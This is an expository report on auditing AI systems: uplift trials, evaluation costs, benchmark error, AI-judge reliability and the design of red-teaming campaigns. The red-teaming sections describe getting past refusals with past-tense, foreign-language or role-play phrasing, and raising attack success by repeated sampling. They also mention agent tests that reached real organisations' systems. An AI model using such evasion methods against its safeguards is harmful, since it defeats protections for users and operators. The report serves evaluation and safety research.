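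The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

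The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group, and recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, and Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% requires about 350 people per group.

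Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the three core tasks with two simpler ones. They estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the work, and for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of them completed the step. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

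The trial can't settle whether the models helped a little, but both intervals exclude a fivefold uplift for these novices and these models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be designed to detect. The trial also measured how often novices succeed without AI, which METR says had been a major point of disagreement.

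The models were already old when the paper came out in February 2026, and its reference list includes documentation that OpenAI and Anthropic published that month for newer ones. The set of models also changed during the trial, as participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August.

A later reanalysis suggests that the age of the models matters. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the AI group's chat logs and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces of DNA, and then used those. Only 29 people used pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Much of the trouble was bad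 advice from the models, and they report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a newer trial could find more uplift. The nonprofit that ran the original trial expects data from a new study of novices in 2026, according to *Active Site*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS.

### When the expensive method is worth its price

Suppose the pharmacy chain's auditor wants to estimate how often the assistant gives dangerous answers, and can use either of two methods. The cheap method costs $0.10 per trial. A program plays the customer and a second model judges the answer. The program is not much like a real customer, so the estimate is off by 5 percentage points however many trials the auditor runs. The expert method costs $200 per trial. A physician holds a realistic conversation with the assistant and judges it, with no systematic error. Under both methods,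 the outcome of one trial has a variance of 0.09, as for a failure rate of 10% (0.1 × 0.9). These numbers are illustrative.

The expected squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance divided by the number of trials. With bias *b*, variance σ², a cost per trial of *c* and a budget of *B*, the auditor can afford *B*/*c* trials, so

$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 c}{B}$$

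For the cheap method this is 0.0025 + 0.009/*B*, and for the expert method it is 18/*B*. The two are equal when

$$B = \frac{18 - 0.009}{0.0025} \approx \$7{,}200$$

The table gives the square root of the expected squared error, which is the typical size of the error in percentage points.

| Budget | Cheap trials | Typical error | Expert trials | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10,000 | 5.0 | 5 | 13.4 |
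| $7,200 | 72,000 | 5.0 | 36 | 5.0 |
| $20,000 | 200,000 | 5.0 | 100 | 3.0 |
| $100,000 | 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 500 | 1.3 |

The cheap method has almost no random error left after the first $1,000, and spending more does not reduce its bias. The expert method becomes better once its random error is smaller than that bias, which takes about σ²/*b*² = 36 trials.

The crossover depends heavily on the bias. If the cheap method is off by 2 points, the expert method needs a budget of about $45,000 to beat it, but if it is off by 10 points, $1,800 is enough. A fixed cost of $20,000 to recruit and train the physicians would raise the crossover from $7,200 to about $27,200. The auditor usually won't know the bias. If they did, they could subtract it and use the cheap method at any budget.

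The better of two methods may still not be accurate enough. At $7,200, both methods have a typical error of 5 percentage points, which is too large to test the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 answers are dangerous. If the true rate is 1%, reducing the typical error to half a point takes 396 expert trials and costs about $79,000.

The cheap method does much better at comparing two versions of the assistant. If it is off by the same 5 points for both, the bias cancels and its low price makes it the better choice at any budget. But that assumption may well not hold. The medical quiz in the first section ranked two versions in the wrong order because it favoured the one that attempted more dosage questions.

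### Delay, access, secrecy and harm

The calculation leaves out several costs that can matter more than fees.

Delay is the clearest drawback of uplift trials. METR reports that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finalising a model's training and planning its release. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and four frontier models came out while it was running. METR suggests running trials perhaps twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use for each new model in between. METR acknowledges that this works only if a company can respond to bad results after release. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

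Waiting is also risky because abilities get cheaper. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of benchmark performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold each year. An ability that only a well-funded evaluator can bring out today may soon be available to many users.

Limited access can restrict which tests auditors run, because the most informative version of a test may need the developer's help. The participants in the laboratory trial used models with the safety classifiers switched off, which an outside auditor can't normally arrange alone. High prices also limit who can test frontier agents independently. Hugging Face argues that academics, government institutes and journalists who try now run out of money before they reach technical limits.

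Some tests have to stay secret to be safe. SecureBio points out that a good test of a dangerous ability should closely resemble the danger, which may mean keeping the questions private and giving up outside scrutiny. Sharing the questions with a few trusted auditors helps a little. Red-teaming has a similar problem. Vaccaro and colleagues note that many campaigns take place in private and produce only short summaries, and that others have little or no chance to reproduce them.

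Testing can also cause harm, and avoiding that harm can reduce validity. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate, so participants never carried out a complete workflow. This was surely the right decision, but as a result even a $1.9 million trial measured separate skills and not the ability to carry out the whole project, which is what people worry about.

Tests of AI agents can harm people who never agreed to take part. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed security tests in which agents reached the systems of real organisations. An auditor planning such a test has to budget for proper isolation and consider who would be hurt if the isolation failed.

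### Whether the three aims really conflict

An audit design is on the *frontier* if no available alternative improves on it in validity, reliability or cost without being worse in one of the others. By definition, then, choosing an alternative that improves on a frontier design in one respect means accepting a worse result in another. It is an empirical claim that no available design is best on all three, and the evidence above supports it for questions like biological uplift. Benchmarks for such questions are cheap to repeat but far from the real activity, while a trial that came closer cost $1.9 million and still had wide margins of error.

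Many designs aren't on the frontier, so an auditor can improve them on two aims at once. Hugging Face describes work by Perlitz and colleagues showing that HELM, the broad benchmark suite from the first section, would have ranked models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computing. An auditor who only needs the ranking could use part of that saving to write better questions and get a test that is both cheaper and more valid. Agent benchmarks can be reduced only 2-fold to 3.5-fold at best while preserving their rankings, because each task is long and variable.

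Other improvements cost almost nothing. For example, correcting the scoring rule that passed a do-nothing agent on 38% of airline tasks makes that benchmark more valid. Auditors can also reuse each other's results. Hugging Face notes that developers, academics and auditors often pay separately for overlapping runs because most publish only a single accuracy figure, without the detailed records others could build on.

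The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser described the basic trade-off in *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957), using the terms "bandwidth" and "fidelity" from communications engineering. With a fixed amount of testing time, an examiner can measure many traits roughly or a few precisely. An auditor with 400 questions faces the same choice. If all of them are about adult painkillers and the failure rate is near 10%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. Spreading them over eight subjects covers far more of what customers ask, but leaves 50 questions for each subject and raises the standard error for each to 4.2 points. Cronbach and Gleser thought a broad, rough test can be the better choice when someone will follow up its results before making a final decision.

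## Automated tests: checking what they measure and reducing noise

An auditor may ask 400 questions about painkillers or spread them over eight subjects. Either way, software has to turn the answers into a score, and every step can introduce error. Using more questions, judges or runs reduces random error but not bias.

### Where error enters

The auditor starts with the *items*, meaning the questions and any answer key. Adding questions reduces the error from using one set of questions rather than another, but it doesn't fix a mistake in the answer key, because the program marks the same good answer as wrong every time.

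The wording of the instructions sent with each question can greatly affect the results. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried five sets of instructions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Four gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. The fifth didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many responses were incomplete. With that version excluded, wording explained less than 3% of the variance in the average score. Including it and counting the incomplete responses as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%.

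If the system is an agent, the auditor also chooses its *harness*, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and feeds the results back to it. A harness that suits one model may limit another's performance. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models, using six harnesses, at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The public leaderboard's margins of error cover only the variation between repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. By those margins, 4 of the 16 pairs of adjacently ranked models differ clearly, but no pair does when the margins also account for the choice of tasks and harness.

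The system's answers also vary from run to run. Repeating a run measures that variation only if the model generates a new answer each time. During the data collection for *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8% of repeat requests to AI judges at first returned an exact copy of the earlier response, because the service handling the requests had stored it. An auditor who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

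Setting the temperature to zero makes answers more repeatable but may not make the test more precise. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) compared two search strategies for an agent that answers questions by searching web pages. When the agent answered repeatedly from the same pages, zero temperature cut disagreement between its answers from 14.3% to 3.4%. The standard error of the comparison barely changed (2.38 points against 2.36), because most of it came from sources other than this disagreement.

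Then the *judge* decides whether an answer is dangerous. It may be strict or lenient with every system, or favour some systems over others. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, AI judges tended to give longer responses higher scores, and length explained 13% to 17% of the variation between systems on public benchmarks.

Finally, to compute the *score*, the program has to find the answer or verdict in a block of text. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes a program that searched for set patterns and could extract an answer from only 44% of one model's responses to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The program counted the other 56% as wrong.

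### Flawed tasks and answer keys

Expert review doesn't catch every faulty item. Human reviewers had already screened the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified for unreliable ones, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of 138 audited problems had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole set is probably lower. But even if all the unaudited problems are sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, corrected its set of very hard mathematics problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), and the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

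The direction of such errors matters to an auditor. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a system look less able than it is, which is a nuisance for a company advertising its coding assistant but dangerous for an auditor checking a claim that the system can't write working attack software.

Language models can now find many of these flaws cheaply. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a program that uses a language model to check for contradictions among a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and computing environment. BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that experts had reviewed several times, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. In one task, the instructions required chemical structure codes, but the scoring program checked for drug names.

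A fairer test used 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts, working independently of BenchGuard, had corrected 24 separate faults. Five models together pinpointed 20 of them for $14.38, or about 29 cents a task. The best single model pinpointed 13. All five also flagged a reference solution that silently dropped two samples, which the experts had not flagged.

People still have to sort the real faults from the rest. The five models produced 383 findings, many of which were duplicates or minor points. But Tu and colleagues say that one pass through the findings that matched no expert correction took less than an hour. Some members of their team work at Phylo, the company that published the 50-task set.

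BenchGuard is meant for tasks with a definite output, so it wouldn't suit free conversation with the pharmacy assistant. An auditor could still use the same idea for written questions by having several models compare each scoring guide with the medicine's official leaflet, then asking a pharmacist to check what the models find.

### Whether the questions fit the claim

A test without mistakes can still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the review of 445 articles by Bean and colleagues mentioned earlier, examined how benchmark creators support the claim that their tasks measure a given property. It warns that weak links between the tasks and the property can lead to misdirected research and to poorly supported scientific claims and policies. It also provides a checklist for benchmark creators.

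An auditor who uses an existing benchmark may not be able to judge this link. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 publications critical of benchmarks and sorts the complaints into nine groups. One is that it's often hard to trace how, when and by whom a dataset was made. The paper cites a finding by Koch and colleagues that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other domains. Eriksson and colleagues found the 110 or so publications by following references outwards from one critical article, so their review is a better guide to the range of problems than to how common each one is.

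Safety tests built from attack prompts can also differ greatly from real user queries, as Kaur found for AdvBench and HarmBench. By two further measures, the benchmarks differed from each other about as much as from the real queries. Running both would therefore cover a wider range of attacks without bringing the test much closer to ordinary use.

A system may also have learned to refuse particular phrasings without learning to avoid the harm. Kaur cites published attacks that get past refusals by putting the request in the past tense, another language or a role-play. The auditor can ask the pharmacy assistant for the same forged prescription in several of these ways and report how often the result changes.

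More generally, an auditor can edit items in ways that should change the result and in ways that shouldn't. For example, rewording a question about a child's dose of paracetamol shouldn't change the correct advice, but changing the child's age from ten years to ten weeks should. This check is cheap because it needs no new expert labels.

Unfortunately, the check can fail without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues tried it on five safety benchmarks with two small open models and ran into five kinds of fault in their own software:

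- Some edits never reached the model. One program was supposed to change the labels on the answer options in two benchmarks, but the scoring program built its own prompts and ignored every change. The model then looked perfectly stable.
- Some edits changed how many answers the program could read, so a shift in the score reflected the reading program more than the model.
- Some scores didn't follow the benchmark's own rules. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes, one model scored 0.99, which looked like near-perfect fairness. In fact the program had treated the stereotypical sentence in each pair as the correct one.
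- One calculation of uncertainty treated the original and edited questions as unrelated samples, which threw away the pairing between them.
- One measure rewarded models for changing their answers, even on BBQ, a test of bias in which a fair model should give the same answer when the question names a different social group.

The team introduced one of the scoring faults while repairing another problem, and the results looked plausible enough to publish until someone inspected the raw outputs. Li and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting raw outputs after every repair, adding an automatic check that would have caught the fault, and publishing a record of all faults along with the results. Their work is a single case study, so it doesn't show how common such faults are. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six of their quality checks, because two of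 the checks were still only proposals.

### Splitting the error into its sources

The usual margin of error treats the questions as the only source of random error. In Messing's examples on safety and political ideology, standard errors calculated this way were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. Adding questions can make the problem worse, because the margin narrows around a result specific to one judge and one wording. In one of his simulations, AI judges compared pairs of chatbot answers. With 2,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals contained the average of the whole judging panel only 78% of the time.

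An auditor can separate the sources of error by running a small pilot in which every judge scores every response under every wording of the judging instructions. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed the mathematics for this, called *generalizability theory*, in the 1970s. If one judge flags more responses than the others throughout, the auditor can attribute the difference to that judge. A judge who is unusually strict only about children's doses is an example of an *interaction* between judge and item, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other.

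Each part of the error shrinks only when the auditor adds more of what causes it. With *N* items, *M* judges, *W* wordings and *R* repeated verdicts, the main terms in the variance of the average score are

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{judge}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}\times\text{judge}}}{WM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NWMR}$$

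The pilot provides estimates of the σ² values. In a *decision study*, auditors put these estimates into the formula, along with the numbers of items, judges, wordings and repeats in a proposed test, to calculate the test's expected precision before paying for it.

Messing did this with items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. He took the responses of four models to 36 prompts, which left 141 responses after he dropped three, and had three AI judges score them. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and the disagreements were concentrated in the remainder. These were the largest shares of the variance in the average score:

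| Source of error | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Interaction of item and judge | 16.7% |
| Interaction of wording and judge | 12.4% |

His decision study started with one judge, one wording and one verdict on each response. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at 9 times the cost. The full design, with three judges, five wordings and eight repeats, cost 120 times as much as the starting point and cut the error by only 5% more.

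The published shares also roughly indicate how cheaper designs would perform. The shares appear to describe the full design, in which the variance between judges has been divided by three and the variance from the interaction of wording and judge by fifteen. Reversing those divisions and applying the formula gives the figures below. These figures leave out the smaller sources of error and could be off by a few points, but they reproduce Messing's 49%.

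| Responses | Judges | Wordings | Verdicts to pay for | Cut in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 | 1 | 1 | 141 | none |
| 423 | 1 | 1 | 423 | 6% |
| 141 | 1 | 3 | 423 | 17% |
| 141 | 3 | 1 | 423 | 39% |
| 141 | 3 | 3 | 1,269 | 49% |

With 423 verdicts in total, adding two judges reduces the error far more than adding 282 responses. Adding wordings also helps, even though wording alone explained less than 0.5% of the variance, because a change in wording affects each judge differently.

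The exact shares are uncertain because three judges are few for estimating how much judges differ. Still, the judge-related terms made up between 68% and 83% of the variance when Messing dropped any one judge. He used his own panel of judges, so the results don't describe AILuminate's official scores. MLCommons, the organisation behind the benchmark, paid his salary for the work.

In other tests, the noise comes mainly from different sources. On MMLU, which is scored against an answer key, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so more questions are a better use of the budget. An auditor therefore needs to pilot the specific test being used, and the pilot mustn't be too small. When Ning and colleagues went from two to five searches per question on the same 48 questions, the estimated share of the variance due to questions fell from 69.5% to 31.6%.

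Averaging several judges also does not correct mistakes they all make. If every judge fails to flag that a common antibiotic interacts with a blood thinner, their average score will be precise but wrong, and only expert labels will reveal the error.

### The ceiling with a single judge

A judge's general strictness matters when the claim concerns an absolute level, such as fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 100. When an auditor uses the same judge to compare two versions of the assistant, the strictness affects both and cancels out, but a preference for one version does not. Messing's analysis omits this interaction between system and judge, while *Ask Which, Not How Good* deals with it directly.

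Let σ²ₛ be the variance of the real differences between systems. For *nᵢ* items, *nⱼ* judges and *nᵣ* runs, the error variance in a comparison is

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

The subscript *si* marks the interaction between system and item, *sj* the interaction between system and judge, *sij* the interaction among all three, and *e* the variation between runs. Reliability is σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²_δ).

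With a single judge, *nⱼ* = 1. As the number of items grows without limit, every term with *nᵢ* underneath falls to zero. The interaction of system and judge has no *nᵢ* underneath, so it stays, and reliability can't rise above

$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

The paper estimates this ceiling for several sets of questions, using 42 systems (14 models with three prompt settings each) and scores from 0 to 5. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling is 0.600 with all nine judges, including a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of another judge. With only the six current judges, it is 0.798.

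The usual standard for good reliability is 0.8, and the paper concludes that a single current judge can't reach it on MT-Bench. That conclusion is too definite, because the estimated ceiling of 0.798 has a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87. The other three question sets had ceilings between 0.829 and 0.929 with current judges. A reliability figure for this kind of test therefore means little unless the auditor also says which judges it covers.

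A ceiling of 0.600 means that the variance of the system-judge interaction is two-thirds that of the real differences. Averaging over two judges would raise the ceiling to 0.75, and over three to 0.82. Having few questions also imposes a limit. With 30 MT-Bench questions, reaching 0.8 would take 25 judges from the wider panel by the paper's calculation, because even an unlimited number would give only about 0.82. With all 80 questions, the paper's variance estimates imply that about five judges would be enough.

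The paper's advice to spend on judges before questions therefore holds only once the test has a reasonable number of questions. Its own calculation of the best split for MT-Bench increases both:

| Budget in verdicts | Questions | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 | 4 |
| 360 | 60 | 6 |
| 1,080 | 108 | 10 |

Better scoring instructions can help as much as extra judges. The figures above come from a generic rubric. Switching to MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and include reference answers for some subjects, raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 with the same systems, questions and eight judges. (The ceiling for the six current judges is also 0.798, by coincidence.) The number of judges needed at 30 questions fell from 18 to 3, and the paper reports no extra cost per verdict.

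Published comparisons often report differences smaller than these figures suggest a test can detect. The paper lists 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on the 0-to-5 scale. All 17 were smaller than 0.54 points, the smallest reliably detectable difference with 80 questions and one judge. That threshold is based on the nine-judge panel and the generic rubric, so a good current judge could probably detect somewhat smaller differences.

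### Asking which answer is better

The ceiling rises almost to 1 when the judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* had four judges compare each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline on 24 questions, showing each pair in both orders. The single-judge ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. This estimate is based on only 11 systems, but even the low end of the interval is above every ceiling the paper found with scores from its generic rubric.

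Pairwise judging, however, is biased toward the answer that comes first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. For one system the gap was 25 points. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this type was 7.0 points, so answer order could easily account for a typical result. An auditor can correct most of this bias by running both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the number of verdicts.

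A pairwise test can support the claim that a new version of the pharmacy assistant is better than the old one, but it can't show that fewer than 1 in 100 answers are dangerous, because both versions could exceed that rate. It also measures rare failures poorly. If each version gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, about 98% of the pairs contain no dangerous answer, and the judge will mostly be choosing on style.

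Reliable verdicts aren't necessarily correct, whichever format the auditor uses. The paper also analysed scores for news summaries, where going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. Agreement with the rankings of three human experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, where 1 is perfect agreement, and stopped improving well before the largest panel. Replacing the AI judges with people wouldn't have removed the noise, since two AI judges were about as consistent as three experts on this task. The analysis covers only one quality of one old set of summaries, so results may differ on other tasks.

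### New questions or repeated runs

With money for 1,000 answers from the pharmacy assistant, an auditor can ask 1,000 questions once or 200 questions five times. Let *Q* be the number of questions and *T* the number of answers to each. The variance of the average score is

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2_Q}{Q} + \frac{\sigma^2_T}{QT}$$

where σ²_Q comes from differences between questions and σ²_T from differences between answers to the same question. If every answer costs the same, the budget fixes the product *QT*, and with it the last term. The other term is smallest when *Q* is as large as possible. So a new question always reduces the error at least as much as a repeat of an old one, however random the answers are.

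Repeating questions is still worthwhile when the auditor has run out of good new ones, as with a fixed benchmark, or when a second answer costs much less than a new question. Auditors also need repeats to test claims about individual questions, such as the claim that the assistant never gives a dangerous answer to any of the 50 most common questions, however often customers ask them.

Ning and colleagues measured the difference for their search agent. They compared three designs that each used about 34 million tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge:

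| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The widest design had a standard error 33% lower than the one with five answers per search. The comparison in dollars was too uncertain to show which of the two was better. Providers discount text they have recently processed, which makes repeated answers from the same pages cheaper, and more questions also mean more searches to pay for. The result comes from one pair of search strategies and one family of models, although the formula suggests the pattern is general.

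### Questions that resemble one another

Those calculations count each question as a separate piece of evidence, which prompts written from the same template are not. To correct for this, Kaur uses a standard formula from survey research. If each template produces *m* prompts, and results within a template have correlation ρ, then *n* prompts carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

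independent ones. This is the *effective sample size*. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the test keeps about 29% of its nominal sample.

If the auditor writes 20 templates about medicines and fills in each one 25 times, the 500 prompts provide about as much information as 147 independent ones. If the assistant passes them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2%, compared with 0.6% for 500 independent prompts. The test therefore can't support the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 answers are dangerous.

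Filling in the same 20 templates more often barely helps. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 200 here, so the bound can't fall below 1.5%. The table shows two ways of doubling the test.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective sample size | Upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 147 | 2.0% |
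| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 294 | 1.0% |

These bounds are approximate. Kaur warns against treating the effective sample size as an exact count and recommends calculating the final figure with a statistical model that includes the correlation.

The correlation ρ matters most when the assistant passes every prompt, but those results don't vary, so they provide no information about how closely failures cluster. The auditor has to estimate ρ from an earlier version that failed some prompts, or assume a cautious value and state it next to the bound.

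## Expert red-teaming: designing campaigns whose results can be compared

To test the claim that nobody can get the pharmacy assistant to explain how to forge a prescription, the auditor has to let people try and change their approach when the assistant refuses. Experts are useful here because a fraud investigator knows which details a forger needs, and a pharmacist notices when a confident answer about a dose is wrong for someone with kidney disease. People who can follow up a strange answer also find failures that nobody thought to list.

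Expert testers' freedom to choose which answers to follow up is the main reason their results repeat poorly. A different tester would follow up different answers and find different failures. An auditor can't remove this variation without turning the exercise into a fixed test, but can decide everything else in advance and write it down.

### Planning a campaign

Planning starts with a *threat model*, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as an account of the AI system, its relevant weaknesses and the situations in which they might matter, including who is using it. In one of its examples, attackers who know something about a company's email assistant try to make it send them private data. In another, ordinary users with no legal training get false legal advice from a chatbot and risk court sanctions by relying on it. The pharmacy assistant faces both kinds of user,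 as the forger is an attacker and the frightened parent is an ordinary user. Testers who play forgers reveal little about what happens to parents, so the auditor needs a separate campaign for each.

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, makes the threat model precise enough to measure against. The threat model has to specify what counts as a success, which goals the testers pursue and what conditions they work under. For the forger, a success might be an answer with enough correct detail to get a false prescription past a working pharmacist. The goals could be prescriptions for 40 named medicines, and the conditions could be two weeks of ordinary customer access.

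The wording of the testers' instructions matters too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found in simulations that changing the instructions changed both the attacks testers produced and the harms they uncovered. The testers were AI models, so the size of the effect on people is unknown, but it is easy to give every tester the same written brief and publish it.

Recruitment is harder to standardise. CSET describes education, career experience, research impact and reputation among other testers as noisy signs of skill. The auditor could also give candidates a practice system with a known fault and see who finds it.

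*Access* should match the threat model, and two campaigns need the same access to be comparable. Software can restrict access without the auditor intending it. CSET examined 23 red-teaming tools and related resources. The ready-made ones are convenient but fixed to one threat model, and the adaptable ones require programming. A pharmacist who can't program may therefore be limited to the threat model the tool's makers chose.

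The *time* each tester has limits what they can attempt. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people had 45 minutes each to provoke harmful output from a language model. They made 82 attempts, about four per person, with an average of 6.7 exchanges per attempt. Participants rated effort higher than any other part of the workload, and one asked to stop ten minutes early. Longer sessions would therefore need breaks, and perhaps a limit on hours per day.

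The same study shows why the *scoring rule* has to cover ambiguous cases. Of the 82 attempts, 52 counted as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts are treated as unsuccessful and 80% if they are treated as successful. An auditor who decides how to treat them after seeing the results can move the rate by 17 points.

The test also needs some harmless requests. Without them, an assistant that refuses every question about medicines would look perfectly secure, even though it would be useless to customers. A textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab recommends including harmless requests so that the results show wrongful refusals as well as security failures.

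Finally, the *record* should include every prompt and response, including those from failed attempts, along with the tester, the time and the system version. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that without such logs, mistakes in calculating success rates are often impossible to correct. Published records are much less detailed. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

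### Fifty testers for an hour or five experts for ten

Stanford AIMS Lab compares two ways for an auditor to use 50 hours of testing time. Fifty testers can each spend one hour on a wide range of attacks, or five experts can each spend ten hours on a single kind of attack. The first design covers more of the ways a system can fail, while the second produces harder attacks, which are needed to distinguish two systems that both resist easy ones.

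Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the pharmacy assistant has two faults in how it handles prescriptions. The first depends on a turn of phrase that 1 person in 20 would use and the rest would never think of. The second takes several hours of patient work to find, and an expert who spends ten hours on prescriptions has a 30% chance of finding it. The table gives the chance that at least one tester finds each fault.

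| Design | Fault that depends on phrasing | Fault that takes hours to reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50 testers, one hour each | 92% | 0% |
| 5 experts, ten hours each, all on prescriptions | 23% | 83% |
| 5 experts, ten hours each, on five different subjects | 5% | 30% |

In the third row, the auditor uses the experts to cover a broad range of subjects. Only one of them tests prescriptions, so both faults will probably go undetected. Five experts are a good choice when the auditor already knows which subject to worry about.

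Using more testers also makes an estimated success rate more precise. Suppose differences in skill give testers' individual success rates a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This variation alone gives the average a standard error of 8.9 points with five testers and 2.8 points with 50. Extra hours from the same five testers wouldn't reduce the 8.9-point error.

The two designs differ in cost because an expert's hour is far more expensive than a volunteer's. They also work well together. For example, twenty people could each spend an hour exploring, and the auditor could then assign three experts to spend ten hours each on the subjects that looked weakest.

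Stanford AIMS Lab recommends a *test specification* to keep a broad campaign from missing whole subjects. It lists the kinds of attack, the minimum number of attempts at each, the intended range of difficulty and the scoring rule. Without one, nobody can tell afterwards how much the testers covered. The specification limits the testers' freedom, so an auditor looking for unlisted failures could leave part of each session unassigned.

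### When attack success rates can be compared

People often use attack success rates from red-teaming campaigns to claim that one system is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for this. The two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which the paper calls *conceptual coherence*, and each rate must validly measure its own quantity.

Medical researchers wouldn't compare three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. The paper shows that AI researchers have done something similar. In a published comparison of two attack methods, one had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. But the first method produced 392 responses to each harmful request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while the second produced only one. The difference in the number of tries could account for much of the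 gap, because if a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With *p* = 1% and *K* = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%. The same weakness therefore gives a rate of 1% under one counting rule and 98% under the other.

The researchers also tested how well repetition alone works. They sent 160 plain requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. An attack method that gets many tries should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

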